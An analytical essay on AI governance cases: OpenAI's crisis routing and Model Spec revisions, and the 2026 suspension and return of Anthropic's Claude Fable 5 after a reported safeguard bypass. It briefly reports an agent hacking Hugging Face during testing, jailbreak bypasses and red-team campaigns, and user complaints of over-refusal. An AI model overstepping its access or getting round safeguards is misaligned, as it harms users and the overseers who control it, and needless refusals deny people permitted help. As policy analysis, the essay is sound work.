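OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good answer, trained the model to meet them, and then measured how often it did. On the company's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. The gain shows that the training worked by OpenAI's definitions, but outsiders cannot tell from it how many people were better off. OpenAI reported the improvements in live traffic as percentage falls, without giving the rates before and after. An 80% fall could mean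 a drop from 10 bad answers in 100 to 2, or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500.

The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o is stronger evidence for routing, because it compares the model that subscribers had chosen with the one that replaced it in a crisis. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones. However, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They were also working with OpenAI, which had chosen difficult cases, so the gap may be larger or smaller in ordinary use. Keeman and Keeman's independent finding that a newer model recognized crises better is consistent with their results.

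### Whether to ask someone in crisis

One objection to the routing is that it was paternalistic, because OpenAI overrode people's choices for their own good. Adults who select GPT-4o to talk about grief may have good reasons, and sadness does not make them unable to choose. OpenAI itself endorsed "treating adults like adults" in its January 2026 retirement notice.

Subscribers could also complain that they were not getting what they had paid for. Some had kept their subscriptions for GPT-4o's manner in emotional conversations, which the router was most likely to send to another model. Switching models mid-conversation could also change a familiar character's voice, and De Freitas's study of Reddit posts had linked such sudden changes to anger and a sense of loss.

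The router was also bound to switch some harmless messages because, like the hypothetical fasting classifier, it had to find a few dangerous messages among many harmless ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a footnote on its measurements, it acknowledged that finding a useful share of dangerous conversations means accepting some false positives, but it gave no error rate for the router.

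A false alarm in routing does less harm than one from a filter that blocks messages, because the user still gets an answer, perhaps a good one. More context could also reduce the errors. In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that only become clear as a conversation develops. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers produced with and without the summaries.

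The best argument for switching models without the user's permission is that asking could keep the switch from helping. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. If ChatGPT asked whether this person wanted a model less likely to agree with them, they might refuse or take the question as further proof of a plot. Someone close to suicide might feel judged and end the conversation. These predictions are reasonable, but OpenAI published no test comparing a silent switch with an announced one.

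This argument applies to asking for consent in the middle of a crisis, not to telling everyone beforehand. OpenAI could have shown all users a short message, when most of them were calm, explaining that ChatGPT sometimes changes models when a conversation suggests danger. It could also have put the model's name in small type beside every answer, so that users could see a switch without an alarming announcement. Some vulnerable users might notice the label and feel watched, but discovering a hidden switch could be worse for them, especially if they already believe that someone is secretly interfering with their lives.

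Letting users turn routing off is harder to defend than labeling it, because someone could turn it off while well and lose its protection when they became ill. Letting users report mistaken switches would carry less risk and help OpenAI estimate how often the router failed.

### A product decision and a safety measure

OpenAI had safety concerns about GPT-4o. Days before releasing GPT-5, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In November 2025, as Wu records, a member of its technical staff called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. But OpenAI gave product reasons for both removals and did not cite danger. In August 2025 it also withdrew o3 and GPT-4.1, and it then returned GPT-4o to paying users, including some of those most attached to it.

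The August removal of GPT-4o fails the necessity test for an emergency response. OpenAI did not claim to be stopping a serious harm, and it could have made GPT-5 the default while leaving GPT-4o in the menu, as it did for subscribers a day later. The quick reversal limited the damage. The release notes accurately listed the models that would disappear, but they gave people no time to prepare. Protest changed the decision, but no outside body had the power to review it, and free users did not get GPT-4o back.

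OpenAI had no emergency in January 2026 either. A company can reasonably retire an old model, since running it takes computing power and staff time, but OpenAI had more than five months after Altman's pledge to ask users how long they needed. Ninety days' notice would have matched what developers and o3's users received. If harm was the real reason, OpenAI should have said so and retired the model much earlier than February.

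Routing was much easier to justify as necessary than the withdrawal. People were talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and OpenAI had reason to think that another model would answer them more safely. Routing single messages to that model was a smaller change than withdrawing GPT-4o from everyone, and OpenAI could switch the router off at once. Routing's main weakness on proportionality was that it also seems to have been triggered by emotional conversations that were not dangerous. The system also had no end date, and OpenAI announced no date for a review.

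OpenAI had described the plan in advance, but its disclosure was still poor. A blog post on September 2 was unlikely to reach most subscribers, and the company explained the live test only after they noticed it. Showing the name of the model in use would have kept Altman's promise without asking anyone in crisis to make a decision. Clinicians could judge the answers and advise OpenAI, but they could not require it to narrow the criteria for switching models or show users when a switch occurred.

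## Revisions to OpenAI's Model Spec after incidents

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added passages on delusions, mania and emotional dependence on a chatbot to its Model Spec. It published its figures on people in crisis the same day. Before it published these passages, OpenAI had already been routing sensitive messages to other models for about a month and had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond differently to distress.

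OpenAI has announced five revisions to the Model Spec since September 2025. A revision protects no one until a model follows it, so lack of time is rarely a good reason for OpenAI not to consult outsiders about the wording.

### Ranked rules and a public log

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. In March 2026 it said that it writes the document mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers, so they can tell whether a strange answer is a fault or intended. The Spec covers the model but not other parts of ChatGPT, such as memory and monitoring. A router that switches between models is also outside the model, so even someone who knows the Spec well could be surprised when a different model answers.

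When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow OpenAI's "chain of command", which has five levels of authority. From strongest to weakest, they are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and the developers who build products on OpenAI's models cannot override root or system rules, so the model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever else the conversation contains.

The other rules are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something different. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as the rule to be objective. Hints can also override a guideline, such as one on tone, so the model may answer casually because the user writes casually. Moving a rule to another level can therefore affect the model's behavior as much as rewriting it.

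OpenAI also promises in the Spec that it will never use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, which would rule out a line like the one that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk. In September 2025 it added a section called "No other objectives", which commits it to training for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. A month later, Nick Turley's message to staff linked to a target of 5% more daily users. The target is compatible with the promise if people come back because ChatGPT is useful, but outsiders cannot see which signals the training rewards.

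Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec. The company says it usually revises the document in response to public complaints, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy or new products. When training produces behavior that contradicts the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the Spec.

When a model's behavior conflicts with a rule, it is sensible to allow changes to either one, because the rule can be mistaken. But a match between them then proves little on its own, since OpenAI may have rewritten the rule to fit the model. The same caution applies to the test scenarios OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the Spec. Newer models scored higher, but OpenAI acknowledged that a small part of the gain came from judging older models by more recent rules.

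The date of each change helps to separate the two cases. OpenAI publishes each version of the Model Spec under its date and lists the changes in a log on GitHub. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) warned that OpenAI would not write a blog post for every update, so readers need the log.

### The Raine family's claim

In an amended complaint filed in October 2025, the parents of Adam Raine alleged that OpenAI had weakened ChatGPT's suicide safeguards twice in the year before their son died in April 2025. Under guidelines from 2022, they said, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to let people feel heard, to point them to help, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, according to the family, OpenAI moved suicide from its list of prohibited content to the subjects that call for care.

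The February text still included the rule "Do not encourage self-harm", which the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists among the rules at what was then the highest level of authority. If the family is right about the earlier guidelines, OpenAI dropped automatic refusal but kept the ban on encouraging self-harm.

Whether that made ChatGPT more dangerous depends on what it then wrote. A refusal can leave a suicidal person alone at the worst moment. A model that keeps talking can urge them to call someone, but it also has many more chances to make a mistake. If a model answers 99 out of 100 such messages safely and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 200 messages has about an 87% chance of receiving at least one unsafe answer.

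In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, in breach of terms that required a parent's consent and forbade users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had tried the family's allegations when OpenAI next revised the Spec, in December. By then ChatGPT was the subject of several lawsuits over suicide and psychosis, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*.

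To prove that the revisions contributed to Adam's death, the family would have to show a link between the revised text and the answers he received. Training may not match the Spec, so a looser rule in February does not prove that the model behaved more loosely in March. OpenAI's training records and internal tests from those months would be better evidence. The 2024 wording also seems kind to people in distress, so readers can easily miss that it may have removed a protection.

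### A revision with public input

Members of the public influenced part of the September 12, 2025 revision. Sixteen days earlier, OpenAI had published the results of its collective alignment exercise, in which about 1,000 people ranked alternative answers to contentious requests.

About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each judged answers to between 5 and 20 prompts without reading the Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. Three of the answers were written to reflect different opinions, and one came from GPT-4o.

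OpenAI reported roughly 80% agreement between participants' rankings and the Spec's, as applied by GPT-5 Thinking. Chance could account for some of this agreement. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, a common way to compare rankings, a random order would match a participant's on 50% of pairs on average. GPT-5 Thinking had also learned from data on human preferences, so it may sometimes have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

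The participants and the Spec largely agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They diverged most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these differences into proposed rules. A model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. Separately, a researcher read the participants' choices as a whole and drafted changes by hand. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this preference.

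OpenAI then updated its guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). A vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), records that OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences. During its review, OpenAI considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. It also pointed out that participants had judged each answer in isolation, so they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

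These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as votes, but they are also reasons to explain the risks to the participants and ask them again, which OpenAI did not do.

OpenAI was less likely to accept a proposed change to a rule the higher the rule stood in the chain of command. The public therefore had the least influence over hard rules, which users cannot change, and the most over defaults, which they can already change by asking. There is a case for this, since a majority might vote away a protection that a vulnerable minority needs.

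OpenAI did not say when the participants gave their answers, so it is unclear how long the exercise took. OpenAI had mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in its February 2025 post. If these were part of the same exercise, public input took at least seven months to reach the Spec.

Much of the September revision was not a response to incidents. OpenAI was releasing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files, and added rules for them. Under these rules, an agent should act only within limits the user has agreed to and prefer steps it can reverse.

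OpenAI also renamed the highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System". The two had previously ranked equally. If an engineer now adds a line to ChatGPT's system prompt that conflicts with a root rule, the model should follow the root rule. Because OpenAI repairs faults by editing prompts, this is a useful safeguard against hasty changes, provided that training makes the model respect the new order.

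### Rules that followed the behavior

On October 27, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm. The February rule had read "Do not encourage self-harm", and the revised section also covered "signs of delusions and mania", according to OpenAI's release notes. Suppose a man writes that his neighbors are sending him coded messages with their headlights and asks for help decoding them. He has not mentioned hurting himself, so a model following the old section would have had to rely on more general rules, such as the one against sycophancy. Under the new text, the model should acknowledge that he is frightened without agreeing that the messages are real or helping him decode them.

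The same revision added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI placed the section at root level, so a company that builds a companion app on its models cannot override it, even if customers want a character who pleads with them to stay. The reactions of Replika's and Character.AI's users had shown how much such a rule can matter to both its supporters and its opponents. OpenAI mentioned no outside consultation on the new section in its announcement, although it had worked with mental health experts on the training that preceded it.

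OpenAI published these rules 24 days after it began releasing the retrained GPT-5 Instant, although it usually aims for the text to be up to three months ahead of its models.

On December 18, OpenAI similarly added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says these principles "have guided our teen safety work to date", including the protections already in place for users who had said they were under 18. Under the principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, treat them as teenagers and be clear about what they can expect. It should also refuse to engage in sexualized or violent immersive roleplay or help them hide harmful behavior.

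The rules can also apply to adults. OpenAI was starting to introduce a model that estimates users' ages, and said it would give people the under-18 version of ChatGPT when their age was uncertain. Adults misjudged as minors could prove their age. This choice protects more teenagers but burdens adults, and those adults who didn't want to provide proof of age had a reason to comment before it took effect.

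The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. eWeek describes OpenAI as having developed them "in collaboration with" the association, which suggests a larger role than OpenAI claimed for it. The review would count as consultation, since the association's comments could still have changed the draft. OpenAI did not say what it changed as a result, or mention asking any teenagers.

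### The two revisions of 2026

OpenAI's next announced revision came eight months later, on August 18, 2026, and was modest. It clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers, which the December text had also covered, and questions based on false premises. For example, if a student asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, the model should correct the assumption before explaining. OpenAI also removed advice meant for older models and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It linked the passages on teenagers to its planned product, ChatGPT for Teens, and did not cite an incident.

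On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the entire Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that its models were taking more consequential actions and needed judgment in situations their instructions did not cover. CNA reported that the revision came amid growing scrutiny of AI alignment, after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing.

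Some of the new rules would fit that incident. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test or a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. It should not use another agent to get around a restriction, and it should support human attempts to correct it or shut it down. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the old and new texts, including these passages, and finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

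The comparison also showed that OpenAI had lowered the authority of one rule. OpenAI wrote in its log of changes that the revision makes "'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle", and thezvi points out that the principle had been at root level. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to free up disk space quickly and not to worry about what it deletes. Under the revision, that instruction can cancel the agent's duty to prefer reversible steps, which it could not do when the principle was at root level.

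The practical effect may be small. thezvi disliked the change but cited the opinion of Opus, an Anthropic model, that users could already authorize such actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave clearer guidance on authorization at the same time. Neither account includes a test of how an agent behaves under each version. The log entry gives only the new level, so readers have to compare the texts to learn that OpenAI weakened the rule's authority.

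OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". According to thezvi, the removed passages included "love humanity" and "be curious". He thinks these are matters of character that OpenAI has mistaken for style.

OpenAI's reason was that the manner of an answer should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, as judged from their feedback and context. That is reasonable for formatting but riskier for warmth and praise, because OpenAI had relied too heavily on user feedback before the sycophancy rollback. OpenAI kept a firmer rule for content. Users can ask for a partisan answer, but the model must not infer from their politics that they want one. For example, if a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about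 a Supreme Court decision, the model should still give both sides' arguments.

Other examples concern agents and private information. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user tells ChatGPT to do whatever it takes to cancel a $150 airline fee, which the airline waives only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it has failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, ChatGPT writes to a user's colleagues about changing restaurants and mentions dietary restrictions without revealing that she is pregnant.

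thezvi's main objection is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. OpenAI had itself written in March that its examples usually involve a hard prompt near an important boundary. Few people would defend inventing a funeral to save $150, so the example leaves readers unsure how the model should handle a request that honest people would answer differently.

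OpenAI invited comments on the values and trade-offs. This time, comments that persuaded OpenAI could still influence the models' behavior, because the models did not yet fully follow the revised text. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while users direct the model's work within those limits.

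| Revision | Background | Outside input |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | New agents and the collective alignment exercise | Rankings by about 1,000 people influenced some wording |
| October 27, 2025 | Conversations with people in crisis | Mental health experts guided the earlier training |
| December 18, 2025 | Lawsuits and new protections for teenagers | The American Psychological Association and other experts saw the principles in advance |
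| August 18, 2026 | Plans for ChatGPT for Teens and newer models | None mentioned in the release notes |
| October 29, 2026 | More capable agents, after the Hugging Face hack | Invitation to comment after publication |

### How Claude's constitution compares

Anthropic published a set of principles for Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer constitution, which Landemore criticized for its narrow authorship. Like OpenAI, Anthropic publishes the text and expects to revise it. The main difference is that OpenAI writes the Spec chiefly for people, while Anthropic wrote the constitution chiefly for Claude, to explain the character and values it hopes the model will have. thezvi contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules, and thinks the October 2026 revision increased the difference.

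When OpenAI moves a numbered rank or adds a prohibition, readers can work out which answers ought to change. It would be harder to predict the effect on any particular answer if Anthropic rewrote a paragraph about what honesty means to a good character. But a model trained on reasons may cope better with cases nobody foresaw, which would reduce the need for hurried new rules.

Neither company has given the public a binding vote. *Collective Constitutional AI* was a research project that tested a full process for using public input, from choosing whom to ask to training and evaluating a model. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected US citizens spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. Companies that wanted federal contracts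 would have to train their models on one of the three.

The chosen texts would stand for two years. OpenAI revised its Spec five times in less than 14 months, so the proposal would slow such changes considerably. Frazier would let a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. This process suits questions about a model's lasting values, but a company that found its model encouraging delusions would still need to act before a hundred people could meet.

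### Disclosure, justification or neither

Publishing a rule after changing the behavior is disclosure if it gives people accurate information they lacked. Users could already read in the October 3 release notes that GPT-5 Instant would respond differently to distress. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec text was still partly disclosure, because it added worked examples and showed that developers could not turn off the rule on real-world ties. The December text was weaker as disclosure because OpenAI did not say when it had begun to apply the principles for teenagers, so a parent reading a child's old conversations could not tell from the text which rules had applied.

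A rule written after a change is poor justification for that change, even when the reasons behind the rule are sound. OpenAI already knew what it had done when it wrote the standard, so meeting the standard is not evidence that the change was right. The clinicians who compared GPT-5's answers with GPT-4o's provided better support for the October changes than the new section did, because they could have preferred GPT-4o's answers.

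The text is still useful because it makes the next change easier to detect. If OpenAI lowers "Respect real-world ties" from a root rule to a default, anyone who compares the versions can find the change, as thezvi did with side effects. This works only if the log records both the old rule and the new one. An entry could also give the date the models' behavior changed and the incident that led to it.

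Under the necessity test, OpenAI had good reason not to wait for public comment before retraining a model that mishandled delusions, but the new Model Spec wording was not urgent. OpenAI could have published a draft of the new sections on October 3 and taken comments from clinicians, patients and their families until October 27, with the new safeguards running in the meantime. Comments that came too late for that version of the model could have influenced the next one, since OpenAI retrains its models several times a year. Anyone looking for a way around the safeguards could read the final text on October 27, so even if OpenAI worried that a draft would help them, it would have given them only 24 extra days.

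## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an order that led the company to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users within five hours. Anthropic had no time to consult anyone, but government officials had set the pace. They did not consult the public either, so the necessity test applies to them as well.

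### Three days online, eighteen offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

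Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then reported a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

Accounts of the next day conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that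 Amodei had refused.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, wherever that person was. The rule covered foreign visitors to the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American citizens and permanent residents could in principle have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

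Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when the suspension took effect. He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and at 9:59 p.m. the script got an error message instead of a reply. The message recommended Opus 4.8, a less capable Claude model, and linked to an explanation.

On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Users had been without Fable 5 for more than eighteen days, about six times as long as they had been able to use it.

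### An order without published reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, and his department declined to comment (News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). The public could read the wording only because Bloomberg had obtained a copy. By contrast, the Italian authority that blocked Replika in 2023 published its order with the evidence for it.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export license. It has often sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

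Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in the order's legal basis. First, the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order also covered citizens of every other foreign country. Second, US law treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the department lifted it.

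Amazon's report may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. After officials approved a list of organizations that would get Mythos, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic had also quarreled with the Pentagon that year over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though Sacks denied any connection.

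The two sides also disagree about what the government knew beforehand. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a source close to the company had earlier said only that the government did not object, which would be a much weaker form of consent. Neither side has published the correspondence.

### Whether the danger was new

Anthropic never denied that the bypass worked. The dispute was over how much it helped an attacker.

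Digital Today reports that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and concluded that the evidence was sufficient. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the standard set by Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards was alarming because of the abilities they restricted, even if the first people to exploit it had found nothing special. If the government had waited for proof that someone could reach those abilities, a hostile state might have reached them first.

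Anthropic answered that the gap led only to routine defensive work. It reported that in its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. In its June 30 account, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability in one case, and that all eight other models it tried could do the same. In the passages Willison quoted from its June 12 statement, the company had mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, so users first heard a milder version.

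Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was less independent than a reviewer the government had also chosen. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the restrictions, organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. The signers had relevant expertise but also an interest in keeping a tool they used, and it is unclear how many had read the report.

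Members of Congress mostly asked for evidence. On June 18, 2026, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. In a letter dated August 3, five senators accepted that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns" but objected that the process was opaque and unpredictable. They asked what standards governed emergency action and how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal.

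The public evidence on the main claims is uneven:

| Claim | Who made it | Public support from others |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic, from its own tests | The open letter made a similar claim; the government published no comparison |
| Eight other models could produce the same exploit code | Anthropic, from its own tests | None with published results |
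| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | None with published results |
| Government testers found the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, describing the testers' view | None from the testers themselves |
| The government analyzed and approved Fable 5 | Lutnick, on June 30 | Anthropic confirmed that the controls had ended |

The testers worked for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If Anthropic described their view correctly, Lutnick's own experts admired the safeguards in place when he issued the order. That weakens the case for the order, but it could still have been justified, because strong safeguards can have one serious gap. In his statement, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick addresses neither the old safeguards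 nor the comparison with weaker models.

### What changed when Fable 5 returned

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behavior described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

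The company did not publish the rate of these false alarms, and the 99% figure is hard to judge without it, because a classifier that blocked every coding request would also catch every attack but be useless to programmers. Fable 5's classifiers were already strict. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones, and it had set this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

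OpenAI had not shown users when it routed their sensitive messages to another model. A programmer who sees a notice that Opus 4.8 has answered can check the work more carefully, use another tool or report a mistake. An attacker can also learn from the notice that an attempt has failed, but might be able to tell that anyway from the quality of the answers.

Anthropic had been less open about another restriction at launch. Willison (2026) reported that the company weakened Fable 5's help with some work on building competing AI models, using methods that users could not see in the conversation. Anthropic announced the policy and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the policy was the cause.

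*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after July 1 that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's warning. The biology complaints were probably about an older restriction, since Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions from the start. Users had only had three days with the original version, so few could have known which limits were new. When Anthropic announced the return, it also limited how much of Fable 5 its paid plans would include, so some people were angry about the price too.

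Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Before launch, Anthropic had invited the public to attack Fable 5's safeguards. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. If a government treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal, few advanced models would stay in service.

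Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility with the administration could have obstructed. Its agreement to the new safeguards therefore does not prove that it now considered the flaw serious.

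### A scale for deciding how fast to respond

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion in June on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed one in its June 30 announcement, and Anthropic later published a detailed draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A high score means |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have |
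| Breadth | The same method works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a real attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find |

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0.

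Anthropic illustrates this with the software vulnerability Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner detects the vulnerability. A developer would therefore have to lower the scores of old findings, never raise them, as other tools improved. A new finding could be urgent for a few months and trivial afterwards.

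Amazon's finding would score at or near the bottom of this scale if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, so a low score cannot show that its position in June was correct. The scale would not have settled the main disagreement either, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain itself. Anthropic did not propose an independent body to assign the score when a developer and a government disagree.

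Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The June announcement set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks, although a deadline would have been needed for the one Amazon reported.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rank security flaws. That system is useful because rival companies and their customers share it. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, but it still called the scale an early draft in late November 2026, and no other company or government body appears to have adopted it.

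### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic relaxed the biology restrictions on August 7. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had blocked almost all biology questions at launch because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

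To make the classifier more precise, staff rewrote its rules on which subjects to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it. This was a limited form of consultation. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut the biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Someone asking what a blood test result means should now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model (Opus 5 at the time of the update), so the change did little for professional researchers.

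The cybersecurity safeguards changed again in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms. Some of that drop came from a new policy rather than a more accurate classifier, because Anthropic now allowed the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Less than three months after the order, Anthropic was openly permitting part of what had alarmed officials in June.

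The company explained the biology change in a separate post that gave the reasons and the remaining limits. It reported the cybersecurity change in the launch announcement for a new model, where people still using Fable 5 had less reason to look.

### Judging the order, the suspension and the classifier

The order does badly on the necessity test. Officials made public no evidence of an imminent attack, though they may have had some in secret, and outside experts who discussed the finding saw little new danger in it. The order also fitted the problem poorly. It barred foreigners, although an American criminal could exploit a faulty safeguard too. It also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners were meant to use with fewer safeguards, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them.

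Instead of a suspension, Anthropic could have sent a wide range of security and coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier, much as it was already doing with biology requests. This would have frustrated programmers but kept Fable 5 running for everyone else. The government could have asked for this, and Anthropic could have offered it on the Friday morning.

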